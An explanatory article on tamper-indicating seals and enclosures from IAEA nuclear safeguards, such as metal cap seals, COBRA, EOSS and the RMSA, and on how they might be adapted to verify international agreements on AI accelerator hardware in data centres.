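# Tamper-indicating seals and enclosures from nuclear safeguards, applied to AI accelerators

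## What a seal does, and what it would have to do for an AI server

A tamper-indicating seal leaves evidence when someone opens whatever it closes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, puts seals on containers and on its own instruments because the inspectors are away most of the time. An inspector who has measured the plutonium in a container wants to know, months later, whether the contents are still the same. Measuring again is complicated and slow, according to Sandia National Laboratories, a US laboratory that develops tags and seals for safeguards, and an intact seal can make it unnecessary. Safeguards specialists use the term "continuity of knowledge" for unbroken assurance that a checked object has not changed since the check.

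Some researchers want to apply the method to artificial intelligence. If two states agreed to limit how they train AI models, each would want to know that the other's declared computing hardware stays where inspectors counted it and does only what the agreement allows. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that governments could start immediately by having inspectors visit data centres, count chips and set up cameras. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect that the seals and round-the-clock video used in nuclear monitoring "could be fairly simple to adapt". Whether they are right depends on how seals work and on what happens inside a server in a normal year.

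### Locks, tags and seals

A lock delays or discourages entry, and a burglar alarm reports it at once, which helps only if guards can respond. A seal does neither, but leaves evidence of unauthorized access for a person to find later, according to *Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006). Johnston, who then led the team at Los Alamos National Laboratory that tested such devices, therefore objects to the words "tamper-proof" and "tamper-resistant". Many seals tear or snap easily, and they are useful because they are hard to mend. Ripping one off does not defeat it, since the next inspector will see that it is gone. Defeating a seal means opening and restoring it, or replacing it with a counterfeit, so that the prescribed inspection does not detect the change. Barrier seals, common on truck and container doors, combine a lock and a seal.

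A tag identifies one particular object. It may be a feature that someone applies or one that the object already has. The simplest tag is a serial number or bar code, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's guide *Chain of Custody, Tags, Seals & Tamper-Indicating Enclosures*. Tags are vulnerable to what Johnston and Warner (2010), in *Better Approaches to Physical Tamper Detection*, call lifting, in which someone moves a tag from one object to another without detection. The serial-number label on a server is only a tag. It identifies the server as long as nobody moves the label, but it doesn't record who has opened the server.

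A seal first needs a closure that nobody can undo unnoticed. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) defines a seal as a device joining the movable parts of a containment, so that nobody can reach the contents without opening the seal or breaking the containment. The glossary therefore treats the container, the means of attachment and the seal as one system. An inspector has to examine all of it, because someone could, for example, take a door off its hinges and leave the seal intact.

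A seal also needs a unique identifier. Otherwise, an intruder could cut it off and fit another of the same make unnoticed. *Choosing Seals* (2006), a set of training slides, recommends the same serial number on every independent part of a seal, stamped too deep to buff away.

Someone also has to inspect the seal, and a fake can be hard to spot. Johnston's team counterfeited ancient clay sealings, using only materials available thousands of years ago, and asked volunteers to pick out the fakes. The volunteers were wrong nearly a third of the time. The fakes were 7.5 to 9.5 percent smaller than the genuine impressions because the casts had shrunk as they dried, but that difference is easy to miss unless the two are side by side. Johnston adds that modern inspectors rarely receive a genuine seal for comparison.

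### Loops, electronics and enclosures

The IAEA's classic seal is a coin-sized cup of copper and brass that secures a loop of wire. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the stranded wire encircles the item and passes between the metal base and a cap that snaps shut over it. This passive seal needs no power, and any evidence of tampering is in the metal and the wire. An active seal has a battery and a circuit that continuously monitors the loop and logs each opening and closing. In the fibre-optic version, the circuit sends pulses of light around a cable, and a missing pulse means somebody has cut or disconnected the cable. Cryptography protects the seal's identity and log, and inspectors can read the log remotely where the equipment allows it.

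Electronic seals can fail, and their batteries run down. They were also not much more secure than non-electronic seals in the Los Alamos tests of 244 seal designs, in which the median attack took 43 seconds. Johnston partly blames inspectors, who tend to trust an electronic reader that passes a seal even when the seal is visibly damaged.

A loop seal guards a joint but doesn't protect the rest of the container. This is a minor worry with a thick steel cask, though the IAEA's glossary mentions that the underside is a complication. Inspectors can run a seal between the cask and an immovable object so that they don't have to lift the cask to check beneath it. Thin-walled equipment needs a tamper-indicating enclosure, a housing whose whole surface shows penetration. Makers of cryptographic hardware have built electronic enclosures for years, with a mesh of electrodes in the walls and a circuit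 that checks the mesh for breaks. That circuit needs a battery, which shortens the life of the device and, according to *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022), makes it more sensitive to its surroundings.

The alternative is a physical unclonable function (PUF), a structure whose random manufacturing variation gives a measurable response that is hard to reproduce. In a PUF enclosure, the device measures the electrical properties of its own mesh and computes a secret key from the result. A hole in the mesh changes the measurements, so the device can no longer compute the key. The protection works even with the power off. This resembles what Johnston calls anti-evidence. An ordinary seal has to store evidence of a break-in until someone looks, and an intruder may erase or hide it. An anti-evidence seal starts with a secret and deletes it when opened, so the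 intruder has nothing to hide and would have to guess the missing secret. With a two-byte secret, the chance of a correct guess is 1 in 65,536.

The devices described so far are tamper-evident, meaning they record an intrusion for later inspection. A tamper-responsive device acts at once. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes responses ranging from deleting the secrets on a chip, known as zeroization, to permanent self-destruction. Petrie and Aarne tie the choice between evidence and response to what the host has promised. Evidence is enough to check whether the hardware did something forbidden in the past, provided inspectors will come to look. If the host has made a commitment about future use, evidence does not stop it from tearing the device open and continuing to use the accelerator, so the enclosure must disable the accelerator before anyone can bypass the controls.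 A PUF alone may be too slow for this, since deriving the key can take seconds, while active sensors react in closer to milliseconds.

### The life of one seal

A factory makes and numbers each metal cap seal. Before issuing it to an inspector, the IAEA records the unique markings on its inner surfaces, as it has done for some 16,000 of these seals a year. The seal is then transported and kept in a store or a bag. At the facility, the inspector closes the container, passes the wire, snaps the cap shut and records which seal is where. On a later visit, an inspector examines the container, wire and cap, removes the seal and fits a new one. Someone compares the old seal's inner markings with the record, and the old seal eventually has to be destroyed.

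The rules for handling a seal at every stage are its use protocol. Johnston (2006), in *Vulnerability Assessments of Tamper-Indicating Seals*, a talk he gave in Moscow, includes informal practices, training and reporting in the protocol. An adversary can attack at each stage. Someone at the factory can make a duplicate. A seal can acquire a defect in transit or storage. An insider can apply the wrong seal, or leave the door unlatched under a good one. An adversary can also target the recorded serial number, or use parts from old seals that nobody destroyed to make counterfeits. None of these attacks requires skill at opening a closed seal. The remedies Johnston's team found were more often changes to how people install and check seals than changes to the device. He concludes that a modest seal used with great care can detect more than a sophisticated one used badly.

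The protocol also has to fit the adversary. An article in Disarmament Diplomacy criticised the tendency to use hardware and methods from domestic nuclear security uncritically for treaty monitoring. A company that seals its own stockroom is on the same side as its guards and most of its staff. Under a treaty, the suspect is the host, the party that holds the goods, and it controls the building, employs the guards and has a workshop on site. The same caution applies to any seal sold to data centres as protection against thieves.

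### Inside an AI server

An AI accelerator is a chip, such as a data-centre GPU, that does the computing for AI models. It sits on a circuit board with fast memory close beside it. One or more boards go into a chassis with ordinary processors, a network interface controller that links the server to others, and a small management controller for power and maintenance. In dense systems the chassis is a flat tray that slides into a rack. Nvidia's NVL72, for example, joins 72 accelerators in one rack. The closer two parts are, the faster they exchange data. Petrie and Aarne put the data rate of Nvidia's H100 chip at about 3 terabytes a second to its memory, 900 gigabytes a second to neighbouring accelerators, and 128 gigabytes a second over the path to the wider network.

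Some of these parts are designed to be easy to remove. Amazon fits its own network controllers into NVL72 systems, and the newer management modules plug in, so an operator can replace one without replacing the motherboard. Petrie and Aarne see this as an opportunity for a verifier to install a monitoring version of either part, but a host could swap it out just as easily.

The crudest way a host could cheat while the inspector is away is to move chips to an undeclared site and leave older boards in the chassis to make up the count. The inspections that Scher and Thiergart describe are mainly meant to keep declared chips from leaving their data centres. Whole servers already reach places that export controls are meant to keep them from. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*, the manufacturer Gigabyte said it had shipped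 servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, reportedly found in Shanghai, to a customer in Malaysia. Nvidia has software that verifies the location and authenticity of GPUs, but it does not report to Nvidia directly and cannot by itself identify smuggled stock.

A host might instead leave the chips in place and disable whatever monitors them. Petrie and Aarne propose a "guarantee processor", a component that observes the accelerator's work and checks it against agreed rules. A version that the verifier adds to existing machines could be ready sooner than one the manufacturer builds into the chip, but a host could separate it from the accelerator more easily. The host might also feed it false readings.

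An extra connection may be the hardest change to spot, because a data centre is full of cables. One of Scher and Thiergart's preferred measures limits the data that can flow in and out of a group of chips, and a single unrecorded cable would bypass this limit. For example, 128 chips might have fast links to each other but only a very slow link to the outside, which is enough for answering users' text queries but not for joining a large distributed training run.

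A chip proves its identity and what software it runs by attestation, a statement signed with a private key inside the chip. Scher and Thiergart call the protection of this key the main security issue for chips that report their own location, since anyone who extracts it can make the chip appear to be where it is not. An inspector who finds the broken seal a month after the break-in learns which chip to stop trusting, but every statement signed with its key during that month is in doubt.

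A host could also break an agreement by running a forbidden training job on untouched hardware, which no seal would detect. Seals can protect the count of chips and the parts that do the monitoring. It helps the inspector somewhat that a large training run needs thousands of chips, since Petrie and Aarne think it would be difficult to defeat seals on a large fraction of a data centre without being caught. This argument is weaker when one theft can compromise every machine. In their example, a host that once obtained the firmware its accelerators need to run could use it to unlock all of them.

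### The cask and the server

A sealed cask can stay closed for years. The IAEA's newer passive seal, made of aluminium and polycarbonate, suits this use well because it needs no tools to apply, no maintenance while deployed and no power. Sandia's specialists worry about underground repositories, where a canister might have to stay verifiable for far longer than any ordinary safeguards task.

According to Petrie and Aarne, a single Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which air or liquid has to carry out through whatever encloses the chip. A server also needs outside connections, and every power lead, network cable and coolant pipe requires an opening in the housing. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* lists cooling and fast connections between chips as obstacles to tamper-proof enclosures for AI hardware. However, data centres give an inspector mains power and, in most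 cases, existing ceiling cameras.

Repair is the harder problem. Petrie and Aarne would prefer an enclosure that is never reopened after closing, but they note that the chance of a fault inside grows with the number of accelerators. Suppose, for illustration, that each accelerator has a 2 percent chance a year of needing hands-on work, and that faults are independent. The chance that an enclosure with n accelerators stays shut all year is then 0.98 to the power n, which is about 85 percent for a chassis of eight and 23 percent for a rack of 72. Installing spare accelerators and leaving the dead ones in place would help in some network layouts but cause trouble in others, such as the grids that link Google's TPU chips. Petrie and Aarne want the real failure rate, among other things, investigated before anyone settles on a design.

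The IAEA can agree with a state that seals may be removed after advance notice, which sets a precedent for authorized opening. But if technicians open servers every week, a host can disguise tampering as maintenance, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) is sceptical that on-site inspection, even with video and seals, can be thorough enough to catch everything. A broken seal does not prove that nuclear material is missing, so the IAEA measures the material again to find out. Servers have no equivalent measurement. Inspectors can quickly request an attestation from the chip, but an intruder who has copied the key can forge it. Opening the chassis and comparing every board with a trusted reference is slower.

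## The IAEA's metal cap seal and its replacement

A photograph in Wagman's *Small device, big effect* shows an IAEA inspector fixing a seal to a valve at a plant in West Valley, New York, in August 1967, during the agency's first inspection of the reprocessing of spent fuel from a power reactor. The copper and brass cap seal dates from the 1960s, and inspectors were still using it by the thousand in the 2020s. It is the obvious starting point for sealing a server because it is cheap, needs no battery, and has been accepted by states for half a century. One weakness, which the IAEA took decades to fix, is that the inspector who removes the seal cannot tell on the spot whether it is the one a colleague attached.

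### Marks on the inside

IAEA staff give each seal its identifying marks before it leaves headquarters in Vienna. They put solder on the inside of the cap and base, scratch it and photograph the result, Heidi Smartt, who leads seal research at Sandia, told Nuclear Engineering International. *Puck Passive Loop Seal* (White, Parada et al., 2024), also from Sandia, reports that they do this by hand. The scratches are random, so even the person who made them would struggle to reproduce them.

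At the facility, the inspector closes the wire loop and snaps the cap on. The wire is a fine cable. Sandia's engineers wanted their own seal to take the same kind of wire, so they used braided stainless steel in a plastic sheath, 1.24 millimetres thick overall. That cable has seven strands of nineteen filaments each, so anyone trying to hide a cut would have to rejoin 133 filaments.

The marks are now shut inside the seal. A host who wants to copy them has to open it first, and the cap does not go back on as it was. The inspector can't see the marks either, so on the next visit the inspector cuts the wire and takes it and the seal back to Vienna. Staff there open the seal and compare the marks with the photograph. They also handle the metal and look for anything odd about it, a check Smartt calls "relatively subjective".

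The inspector has meanwhile fitted a new seal to the container. If the old one turns out to be a fake, somebody may have changed the contents before the new seal was fitted, and the host has since had time to hide the evidence. The IAEA therefore has only provisional assurance until Vienna reports. This delay matters little for a store that inspectors visit once a year, but it would matter more where an inspector has to decide the same day whether a machine may keep running.

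### How many seals

In 2020 the IAEA said it distributed and verified over 15,000 cap seals a year, during about 2,000 inspections. For 2021 it reported over 17,000 verified passive seals and a total of 27,900 seals of all kinds. The latest figure, in its annual report for 2024, is about 25,800 "passive and active seals or containment systems", or about eight for each of that year's 3,155 verification activities. The 2021 count was worded slightly differently, so the apparent fall may not be real.

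A data centre with 100,000 accelerators, eight to a chassis, has 12,500 chassis. Putting one seal on each chassis and checking it once a year would require almost half as many seal checks as the IAEA now makes worldwide each year. Inspectors could instead check a random sample or seal whole racks, but they could not simply adopt the IAEA's current methods and staff.

### Why the IAEA wanted another seal

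According to Smartt, the metal in a cap seal costs about a dollar, and the expense is in the examination, which takes about two members of staff. If they each work 220 days a year, examining 17,000 seals means 39 a day each, or one every 12 minutes. Some of those passive seals were probably of other types, so the examiners may have more time for each cap seal, but still not long to look for a careful forgery.

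The cap seal's age was also a problem. White and colleagues point out that inspectors replace individual seals periodically because a seal left on a container for years gives an adversary time to plan an attack and then benefit from it. They apply the same reasoning to designs, because an adversary who finds a weakness in a type of seal can exploit it for as long as inspectors use that type, even if they replace the individual seals. By 2024 the cap seal had been in use for more than 45 years.

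A replacement for the metal cap seal was already on the list of technologies for a seals workshop that the IAEA planned for November 2011, with glass and ceramic as suggested materials. In June 2020 the agency published a procurement notice, *Field-Verifiable Passive Loop Seal* (2020), and gave inventors until 27 July to send proposals on paper. In the accompanying article, *Safeguarding the Future*, it asked for a seal that inspectors could authenticate on site without breaking it and that would make tampering more obvious.

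A new seal also had to suit people who were used to the old one. *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use* (Enders, Baird and colleagues, 2021), written by IAEA staff, describes the cap seal as ingrained in the culture of safeguards. The staff had to balance cost, security and ease of use. The new seal also had to be acceptable for joint use, since the agency shares some of its equipment with state and regional authorities.

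### What the requirements ask for

The notice came with about 40 requirements, several of which cover rough treatment. The seal's body must survive a 1.2-metre fall and being stepped on. It must also last up to three years at temperatures from −50 to +150 °C, which White and colleagues, who used the list as a guide for a colour-changing seal called Puck, found "somewhat far-reaching". *Puck Passive Loop Seal* (Smartt, Corbin and colleagues, 2023) quotes another requirement, that the wire, once caught inside the seal, must not pull out under a constant load of at least 30 kilograms. Sandia's team had hoped to glue the wire in place but gave up the idea because of this load.

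Other requirements concern deception. The seal needs an identity that an inspector can measure and nobody can reproduce. Both the wire and the body must show tampering, and nobody should be able to remove the wire and put it back unnoticed. The inspector should need few tools or none. Many loop seals are on the market, but White and colleagues say commercial products do not meet the agency's requirements, so a data centre that buys seals from a catalogue should not assume they provide treaty-grade protection.

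Conditions in a data centre are milder than at a nuclear site in most of these respects. Few seals would need to survive −50 °C, and none should be exposed to the radiation that some safeguards seals have to withstand. The load requirement might be the exception. If a loop ties a heavy server tray to its rack, a technician who forgets the seal and pulls the tray could put a lot of force on the wire, and inspectors would then have to work out whether the damage was an accident or an attack.

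### The field verifiable passive seal

The IAEA asked outsiders for ideas but adopted a design from an internal project. It tested prototypes in field and extreme conditions before choosing the field verifiable passive seal, which is made of aluminium and polycarbonate. The manufacturer etches a unique pattern into the surfaces of the parts, which replaces the old seal's solder and scratches.

The biggest change is in how inspectors check seals. The inspector carries a reader, an iPhone running an application, with a special lens and light attached. When fitting a seal, the inspector enters its location and takes three reference photographs, and the reader sends the location and photographs to the agency. On a later visit, the inspector photographs the seal in place and compares the new pictures with the old. The software also records who attached and checked each seal, and when, which staff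 used to do by hand. Because inspectors don't have to wait for results from Vienna, one who finds a bad seal can ask during the same visit for the container to be opened and measured.

Checking the new seal on site also has drawbacks. The decisive examination now takes place on the host's premises with a phone, whereas the cap seal was examined in the agency's own building by people the host never met. The old seal's marks were also kept out of sight, but a host may be able to study a pattern that a camera can read on site. The IAEA relies on the etching being too fine or too complicated to copy, and on other tamper-indicating features that it does not describe in public. Johnston's warning about inspectors who trust an electronic reader over a visibly damaged seal applies here as well. A careful protocol would have the inspector examine the wire and the container before using the phone,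 and take a few randomly chosen seals back to the agency for closer examination.

### How far the replacement has got

The IAEA demonstrated the new seal in 2022, at its General Conference and at its safeguards symposium in November. It had made a small number for early use and planned to expand from 2023 and eventually replace all the copper and brass seals. In 2024, Nuclear Engineering International reported that the new seal was still in pilot use and that expansion was due in the coming months. The IAEA's 2024 annual report has a photograph of an inspector's reader checking one of the new seals, but it gives only a single total for seals of all kinds, so the new seal's share is unknown.

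The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists the abilities for which its safeguards department still needs outside money or help. They include developing, deploying and maintaining new containment technologies "with improved security and efficiency", though this is not among the 17 items that the department marks as most urgent. Inspectors evidently had the new seal by 2024, and there is no sign that the old one had gone out of use by early 2026. Going from a public call to general use has taken more than five years, even with a single customer and an established supply of seals. Proposals to seal AI hardware quickly would therefore do well to begin with seals that already exist.

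### Who may put a seal on and who may take it off

An inspector is normally present both when a seal is applied and when it is removed. According to *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* (2017), a Sandia project, the IAEA sometimes allows a facility's operator to apply seals or to remove them, but not to do both.

The rule ensures that an inspector sees the seal in place on the cask at least once. If the operator attaches the seal and an inspector removes it at the destination, the inspector can see that the wire runs through the lid, that the seal is the right one and that nobody has disturbed it. If an inspector attaches the seal and the operator removes it, the inspector has seen the cask closed, and the agency can examine the returned seal. If the operator does both, even an improved metal seal could come back genuine and undamaged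 from a cask that stood open the whole time, because only the operator, the party under suspicion, saw how it was used.

Sweden's plan for its spent nuclear fuel makes the rule hard to follow. Workers at one plant will encapsulate the fuel, and transport casks will take it to an underground repository. Someone must seal the casks before they leave, and someone must check and remove the seals on arrival, roughly every day for several decades. Even if the operator does one of these jobs, the IAEA still needs an inspector continuously at one site or both. Mistakes are also permanent, since nobody can measure a canister again once it is underground.

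Sandia's project therefore studied whether a seal could be good enough for the IAEA to let an operator apply, check and remove it. The researchers thought such a seal could also save inspectors' time on many other jobs. It would have to provide evidence the operator could not fake of how and when the loop closed, as well as evidence that it stayed closed. The new seal's automatic record of time, place and user provides some of this evidence, but the operator would be holding the reader. In January 2026, nine years after the Sandia project, tracking transport casks without an inspector present was still one of the IAEA's 17 most urgent needs.

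AI servers would run into this problem sooner than the Swedish casks. If 2 percent of accelerators need hands-on work each year, as in the earlier illustration, a data centre of 100,000 would need 2,000 repairs a year, or between five and six a day. Each repair means removing one seal and attaching another at the same rack within an hour or so. The operator's own technicians are the natural people to do both, which the IAEA does not allow.

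### Yongbyon, December 2002

All of these precautions are against a host who cheats in secret. North Korea broke its seals openly. It had frozen its nuclear complex at Yongbyon under a 1994 agreement with the United States, and IAEA seals and cameras covered the reactor, the reprocessing plant and a pond holding about 8,000 spent fuel rods, from which it could extract plutonium. In December 2002 it announced that it would restart the reactor and asked the IAEA to remove the seals and cameras. Later that month, its staff cut the seals themselves and disabled the cameras. The inspectors had to leave the country at the end of the month, and in January 2003 North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested its first nuclear device in 2006.

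The IAEA knew almost at once that somebody had cut those seals, and it said so publicly. The cutting was detected, so nobody defeated the seals in the specialist sense, which means opening them without detection. The seals did their job by turning what might have been a quiet diversion into an open breach with a known date, which other governments could have acted on. They did not stop the rods from leaving the pond, and a thicker wire would not have stopped them either.

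The IAEA then no longer knew what was happening at Yongbyon. Inspectors returned for a time later in the decade but had to leave again in 2009. In its annual report for 2024, the agency said it had no access to Yongbyon and could not confirm what was happening at the facilities there without it. In April 2026 its director general, Rafael Grossi, spoke of "a rapid increase" in activity at North Korean nuclear sites, according to AP's *UN nuclear chief urges strict Iran checks in any deal to end war* (2026).

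Passive seals also depend on access, because inspectors must visit them to check them, unlike active seals that are read remotely. Iran is the current example. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by late June 2025, after the military attacks began. Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access* reports that Grossi was still asking to verify 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The agency's guidelines call for checking such material every month, according to AP. If any of it is under passive seals, they may be intact, but the agency can't know until someone inspects them.

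For accelerators, the time between breach and harm would be shorter than at Yongbyon. Spent fuel has to be reprocessed before it can be used in a weapon, which takes months. Servers need no such conversion, so a host that cut the seals in the morning could start a forbidden training run the same day, and would need only to finish it before other governments agreed on a response. A seal is therefore most useful in an agreement where someone is ready to act on a broken one, and where a run takes long enough for them to do so.

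### A cap seal on a server

An unpowered seal suits servers, even though they have electricity at hand, because inspectors also need to account for hardware that is switched off, including spare boards in a storeroom and machines waiting for disposal. A cap seal works the same way on this hardware as on a running rack, and the host cannot cut the power and then blame the outage for a gap in the record.

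The drawback of single use is that a technician who opens a sealed chassis to change a fan cannot close the same seal again. This is deliberate, since a seal that reopens cleanly for a technician may also do so for anyone else. Every authorised opening therefore requires a new seal, a new record and the examination or destruction of the old seal. At a dollar each, the seals for 2,000 repairs a year cost only about $2,000, and the main expense is having an inspector present.

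One option is to leave faults unrepaired until the next inspection. If inspectors come once a month and nobody opens a seal in between, a broken machine stands idle for half a month on average. In the data centre of 100,000 accelerators, if each fault disables a whole chassis of eight, about 0.7 percent of the accelerators are idle at any time, which an operator could probably tolerate. If the seal closes a rack of 72 and one fault stops the whole rack, nearly 6 percent are idle, which is very expensive given the price of the hardware. An operator bound by the IAEA's rule will therefore want small sealed units and networks that can work around a failed unit, even though inspectors would rather have fewer seals to check.

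## Fibre-optic loop seals read on site or by radio

IAEA inspectors had loop seals that they could check without removing them long before the agency chose its field verifiable passive seal. These seals use an optical fibre in place of the cap seal's steel wire. The fibre guides light along a thin core of glass or plastic, and a cut stops the light. Rejoining the fibre restores the light only if the two ends of the core meet almost exactly, and even a good joint usually loses some of it. Measuring the light at the end of the loop therefore tests its whole length at once, whereas an inspector checking a wire has to find the joint. According to the IAEA's 2011 handbook *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment*, inspectors were due to receive an eddy-current probe for checking wires in 2012.

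### COBRA

The COBRA seal is passive and uses a cable of many plastic fibres. Sandia designed it for the IAEA, and Harvey's *An In Situ Verifiable Security Seal System for International Safeguards* describes the original system. The inspector cuts a length of cable, passes it through the closure and puts the ends into a hinged two-piece body. As the body closes, a serrated blade inside severs some of the fibres at random. The inspector then pushes the seal into a receptacle on a special camera, which photographs it automatically. Light sent into the cable comes out only through the fibres that the blade missed, so the photograph shows an irregular pattern of bright dots. On the next visit the inspector photographs the seal again without removing it from the container and compares the two pictures.

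The comparison tests both the loop and the identity of the seal. Someone who cut the cable and rejoined it would have to match each fibre with its own other half, because a fibre joined to its neighbour would put a dot in the wrong place. A replacement seal would have a new random pattern. The pattern forms only when the inspector closes the seal, so nobody at the factory or in the storeroom can copy it in advance, as they might copy the scratches in a cap seal. The reference photograph needs protection, since an adversary who could replace it would not have to copy the pattern.

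Sandia later revised the system in response to users' suggestions (Drayer and Ystesund, 1989, *Laboratory/Field Evaluation of Modified Cobra Seal System*). In the fifth version, COBRA V, the manufacturer mixes reflective metal particles into the plastic of the seal's body, where they set in a random arrangement. The inspector's picture shows their reflections along with the fibre ends, so a forger would have to reproduce both.

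The COBRA never replaced the cap seal. Hymel (2014), who worked on seals at Sandia, reported in *Material Sealing and Monitoring* that the IAEA used about 1,200 COBRA seals and 18,000 cap seals a year. Hymel also wrote that the COBRA costs more than an ordinary loop seal, takes longer to install and is sensitive to radiation.

### VACOSS and EOSS

If an inspector checks a COBRA seal in March and finds it damaged in June, the inspector knows only that somebody interfered with it between the two checks. An active seal can narrow the time down to the minute. The IAEA's first active seal was the variable coding seal system (VACOSS), designed in the late 1970s. Its battery-powered microprocessor recorded each opening and closing of a fibre cable, and inspectors read the list with a palmtop computer. *The Design and Quality Assurance of the VACOSS Series Production Model* (Richter, Stein and colleagues,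 1988) lists a service life of more than one year for the standard lithium battery. By 2011 the manufacturer no longer supported VACOSS, and the IAEA was replacing it with the Electronic Optical Sealing System (EOSS).

Germany paid for the development of EOSS as part of its support for the IAEA, and Euratom, the European safeguards authority, took part, according to Richter, Rosenstock and colleagues (2004). The seal sends a pulse of laser light around its loop about every 125 milliseconds. To hide a cut, an intruder would have to rejoin the fibre between two pulses, and the IAEA knows of no way to splice it that quickly. The IAEA gives the fibre's diameter as 9 micrometres, which is the usual width of the light-carrying core in this type of fibre.

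This makes the box at the end of the loop a more attractive target than the fibre. EOSS has a small tamper-indicating enclosure, with switches that detect the opening of the housing and a foil of fine wires that covers the whole inside to detect drilling. When either registers an intrusion, the seal deletes the cryptographic keys that protect its messages and cannot be used again in that state. A separate emergency battery, which lasts about ten years, holds enough power to erase the keys. The main batteries sit in an outer housing, so IAEA staff can change them without disturbing the protected electronics.

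EOSS records the time, date and duration of each opening. Because of this log, the IAEA can relax its usual practice slightly and let staff of the operator or the state attach an EOSS, provided that IAEA inspectors verify it before anyone detaches it. The agency can also connect the seal to a surveillance camera to capture what happened around the time the loop opened.

### The Remotely Monitored Sealing Array

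Sandia's Remotely Monitored Sealing Array (RMSA) lets inspectors monitor seals without visiting each one or running a cable to it. *The development and application of the Remotely Monitored Sealing Array (RMSA)* (Schoeneman, 2010) describes it as a set of relatively cheap active seals for containers of nuclear material. Each seal reports by radio to a "translator", a box that stores the reports and passes them to the inspectors' computer. An earlier radio seal, the T-1, worked in much the same way.

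The seal sends coded pulses from a low-power LED around a loop of plastic fibre. Without the coding, it could not distinguish its own light from a substitute lamp's. The seal also measures the intensity of the returning light, according to the *Remotely Monitored Seal Array (RMSA) User's Manual* (2016) from Canberra, the instrument company that sells the system. It logs any reading outside the set limits, so it could still reveal a clumsy splice that lets most of the light through.

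Most of the electronics sleep to save power. The processor wakes when the loop changes, when someone disturbs the case or when a valid request arrives. It records the event with the date and time, encrypts the message and transmits it. If the translator does not acknowledge receipt, the seal tries up to three times, waiting a random interval between attempts, and then stops. The message stays in the seal's memory, and the inspector can request it later. Sandia calls this method "sign, store and forward".

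Between events the seal sends routine "state-of-health" messages, so the inspectorate can notice when a seal stops transmitting. Schoeneman's *Applications of Next Generation Remote Monitoring System Technologies (NGRMS)* gives the typical rate as two a day, and warns that any gap in the data casts doubt on the conditions in which the seal collected the rest. The memory holds about 2,000 routine messages, a little under three years' worth at that rate, after which new messages overwrite the oldest. The translator, which has far more space, keeps a copy. *Remote Monitoring Seal System* (Schoeneman, 2008) gives the clock's error as no more than about two minutes a year.

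The radio works at low power in the 900 MHz band and needs no licence under the American rules that Canberra cites. Schoeneman mentions a choice of two frequency bands. Sandia's presentations of 2008, 2009 and 2014 give no range in metres. The translator records the strength of the signals it receives, so an installer can test a position before relying on it. That test would be essential in a hall full of steel racks, where a range measured in an open storeroom would not mean much.

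### Who can check a record, and who can forge one

An inspector reading a log in Vienna has to know that it came from the seal, so the seal uses a secret key to compute a short code from each message and sends the code with it. Anyone who changes the message without knowing the key cannot produce the matching code. Each message also contains a time-dependent value and an identifier, so that an old report of an intact loop cannot be mistaken for a current one. The translator relays the messages but cannot read or check them, and Canberra treats it as insecure equipment. The review software marks any message that fails the check as corrupt.

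The choice of key determines whom both parties have to trust. With a symmetric cipher such as AES, which the RMSA uses, the same key creates and checks the code, so anyone who can check a message can also forge one. If the inspectorate keeps the key to itself, the host must trust the inspectorate's account of what the seal reported.

For equipment that several parties share, Schoeneman proposed adding a processor that signs messages using public-key cryptography. The inspectorate loads the private key into the seal before deployment and gives the public key to everyone who wants to verify signatures. The host can then verify a report of an opening but cannot forge a report that the loop stayed closed. However, the inspectorate might keep a copy of the private key and use it to forge a report of an opening. Two rival states monitoring each other's data centres would do better with seals that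 generate their own private keys and never release them.

A data-centre operator may refuse to let a sealed box transmit encrypted messages from a room full of valuable software, because the operator can't read them. The inspectorate could sign the messages and leave them unencrypted, or decrypt them for the operator afterwards, which Schoeneman considers acceptable.

### Cost, time and records

The table sets out the documented properties of a passive seal and two active ones, from the IAEA, Canberra and Sandia.

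| | COBRA | EOSS | RMSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of loop | Cut to length on site | More than 1,000 m | 1 to 30 m in Canberra's manual; up to 50 m in Sandia's descriptions |
| Test of the loop | Photograph at each visit | Laser pulse about every 125 milliseconds | Coded LED pulses and a measurement of light intensity |
| Power | None | Two lithium AA cells, two years; external supply possible | Two lithium AA cells, about four years |
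| What the inspector gets | A match or a mismatch | Time, date and duration of openings | Times of openings, tampering and abnormal light readings |
| Reading | Camera placed on the seal | Dedicated reader or remote connection | Radio, or a handheld reader at very short range |

Hymel rates passive seals as typically cheap to apply and read, and active seals as more expensive, with a reading system to buy and maintain, but he gives no prices. The IAEA's usage suggests this difference matters, since around 2006 it used about 30,000 passive seals a year and only 2,000 active ones.

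Reading a seal has a greater advantage over replacing it when the seal is hard to reach. Germany expected to have more than 1,000 casks of spent fuel in storage buildings, with the seals on top of casks about six metres high. In *Sealing Systems in German Spent Fuel Storage Facilities* (2017), Aymanns, Rezniczek and colleagues point out that replacing a seal there takes more time and exposes people to more radiation than reading one in place or remotely. Server racks are easy to reach and not radioactive, so the benefit in a data centre would depend on the number of seals and how far inspectors have to travel.

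Remote reading itself is cheap. The IAEA has used remote monitoring routinely since 1997, and by 2010 it had connected 233 camera and radiation-monitoring systems to Vienna. It compared the monthly cost of communications to that of a household internet connection, and its computers fetched data on the equipment's condition every night. It still required a cost-benefit analysis for each new proposal, because the amount of inspectors' time saved varies by facility.

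Batteries are the recurring expense. Sandia tried powering the RMSA from solar cells at a nuclear store at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. Smartt's *Energy Harvesting RMSA Field Test* explains that lithium batteries are expensive and toxic, and that changing them exposes staff to radiation. Power is available throughout a data centre, but it belongs to the host, and Hymel lists independence from the operator's supply as a desirable quality in a seal. An external supply could reduce battery use, but the seal would still need enough charge of its own to keep monitoring through a power cut.

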